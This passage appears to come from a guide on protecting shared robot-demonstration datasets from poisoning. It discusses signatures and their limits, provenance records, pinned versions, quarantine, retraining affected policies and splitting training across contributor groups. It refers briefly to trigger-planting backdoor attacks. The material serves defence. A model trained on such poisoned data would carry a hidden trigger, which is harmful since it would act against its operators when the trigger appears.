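Signatures would make some attacks harder. If an outsider edited someone else's signed episode to plant a trigger, as in the Lego attack, the signature would no longer match. The outsider would have to sign the altered episode with a different key, and maintainers could notice that its images also appear in another contributor's recording.

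Signatures don't stop an attacker who records and signs their own episodes. In Zhang and colleagues' workshop attack, an object really sat on the table and the arm really dropped its load, so every file would be authentic. A signature proves which key signed the data and that the data hasn't changed since, but it does not prove that the key's owner meant well, performed the task correctly or has only one key. Someone could also have stolen the key.

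Ordinary processing breaks signatures because it changes a file's hash. The SmolVLA team rewrote instructions, for example, and other teams convert files or cut out pauses. Whoever makes such a change should sign a new record containing the hashes of the old and new files and a description of the change. Someone who later finds a strange word in an instruction can then tell whether the contributor or the rewriting model put it there.

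### Fixed versions, quarantine and removal

A review is of little use if the contributor can replace the files afterward. Datasets on the Hugging Face Hub are Git repositories, so each saved version has its own identifier. Trainers can request the exact version that someone reviewed and record its identifier with the finished policy. They should also keep a copy, because the contributor might delete the original.

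New submissions can wait in quarantine, a separate area that nobody trains on, until the checks are complete. The delay does little harm, since robot data don't go stale in a few weeks. If somebody reports a suspicious episode, the maintainers can move everything from that contributor back into quarantine while they ask questions, which is fairer to an honest novice than deleting it.

Deleting poisoned episodes from the pool doesn't fix policies already trained on them. If the trainers recorded which versions of the dataset they used, they can find the affected policies and retrain them without the attacker's data. They have to start from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the policy was trained on any of that data, because further training on clean demonstrations doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

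Training separate models greatly reduces the work of removing a bad contribution. If each of nine groups of contributors has its own policy, an attacker with one account affects only one policy, and retraining it takes about a ninth of the work of retraining them all. The robot could keep running on the votes of the other eight in the meantime.

Policies that other people have built are harder to reach. A laboratory may have downloaded an affected policy, adapted it to its own arm and passed it on. If access to a dataset is gated, the owner's download records would show who downloaded the data, but not who downloaded a policy trained on it. Developers who publish a policy could therefore list the dataset versions used to train it, so that its users can check the list when a maintainer announces a removal.
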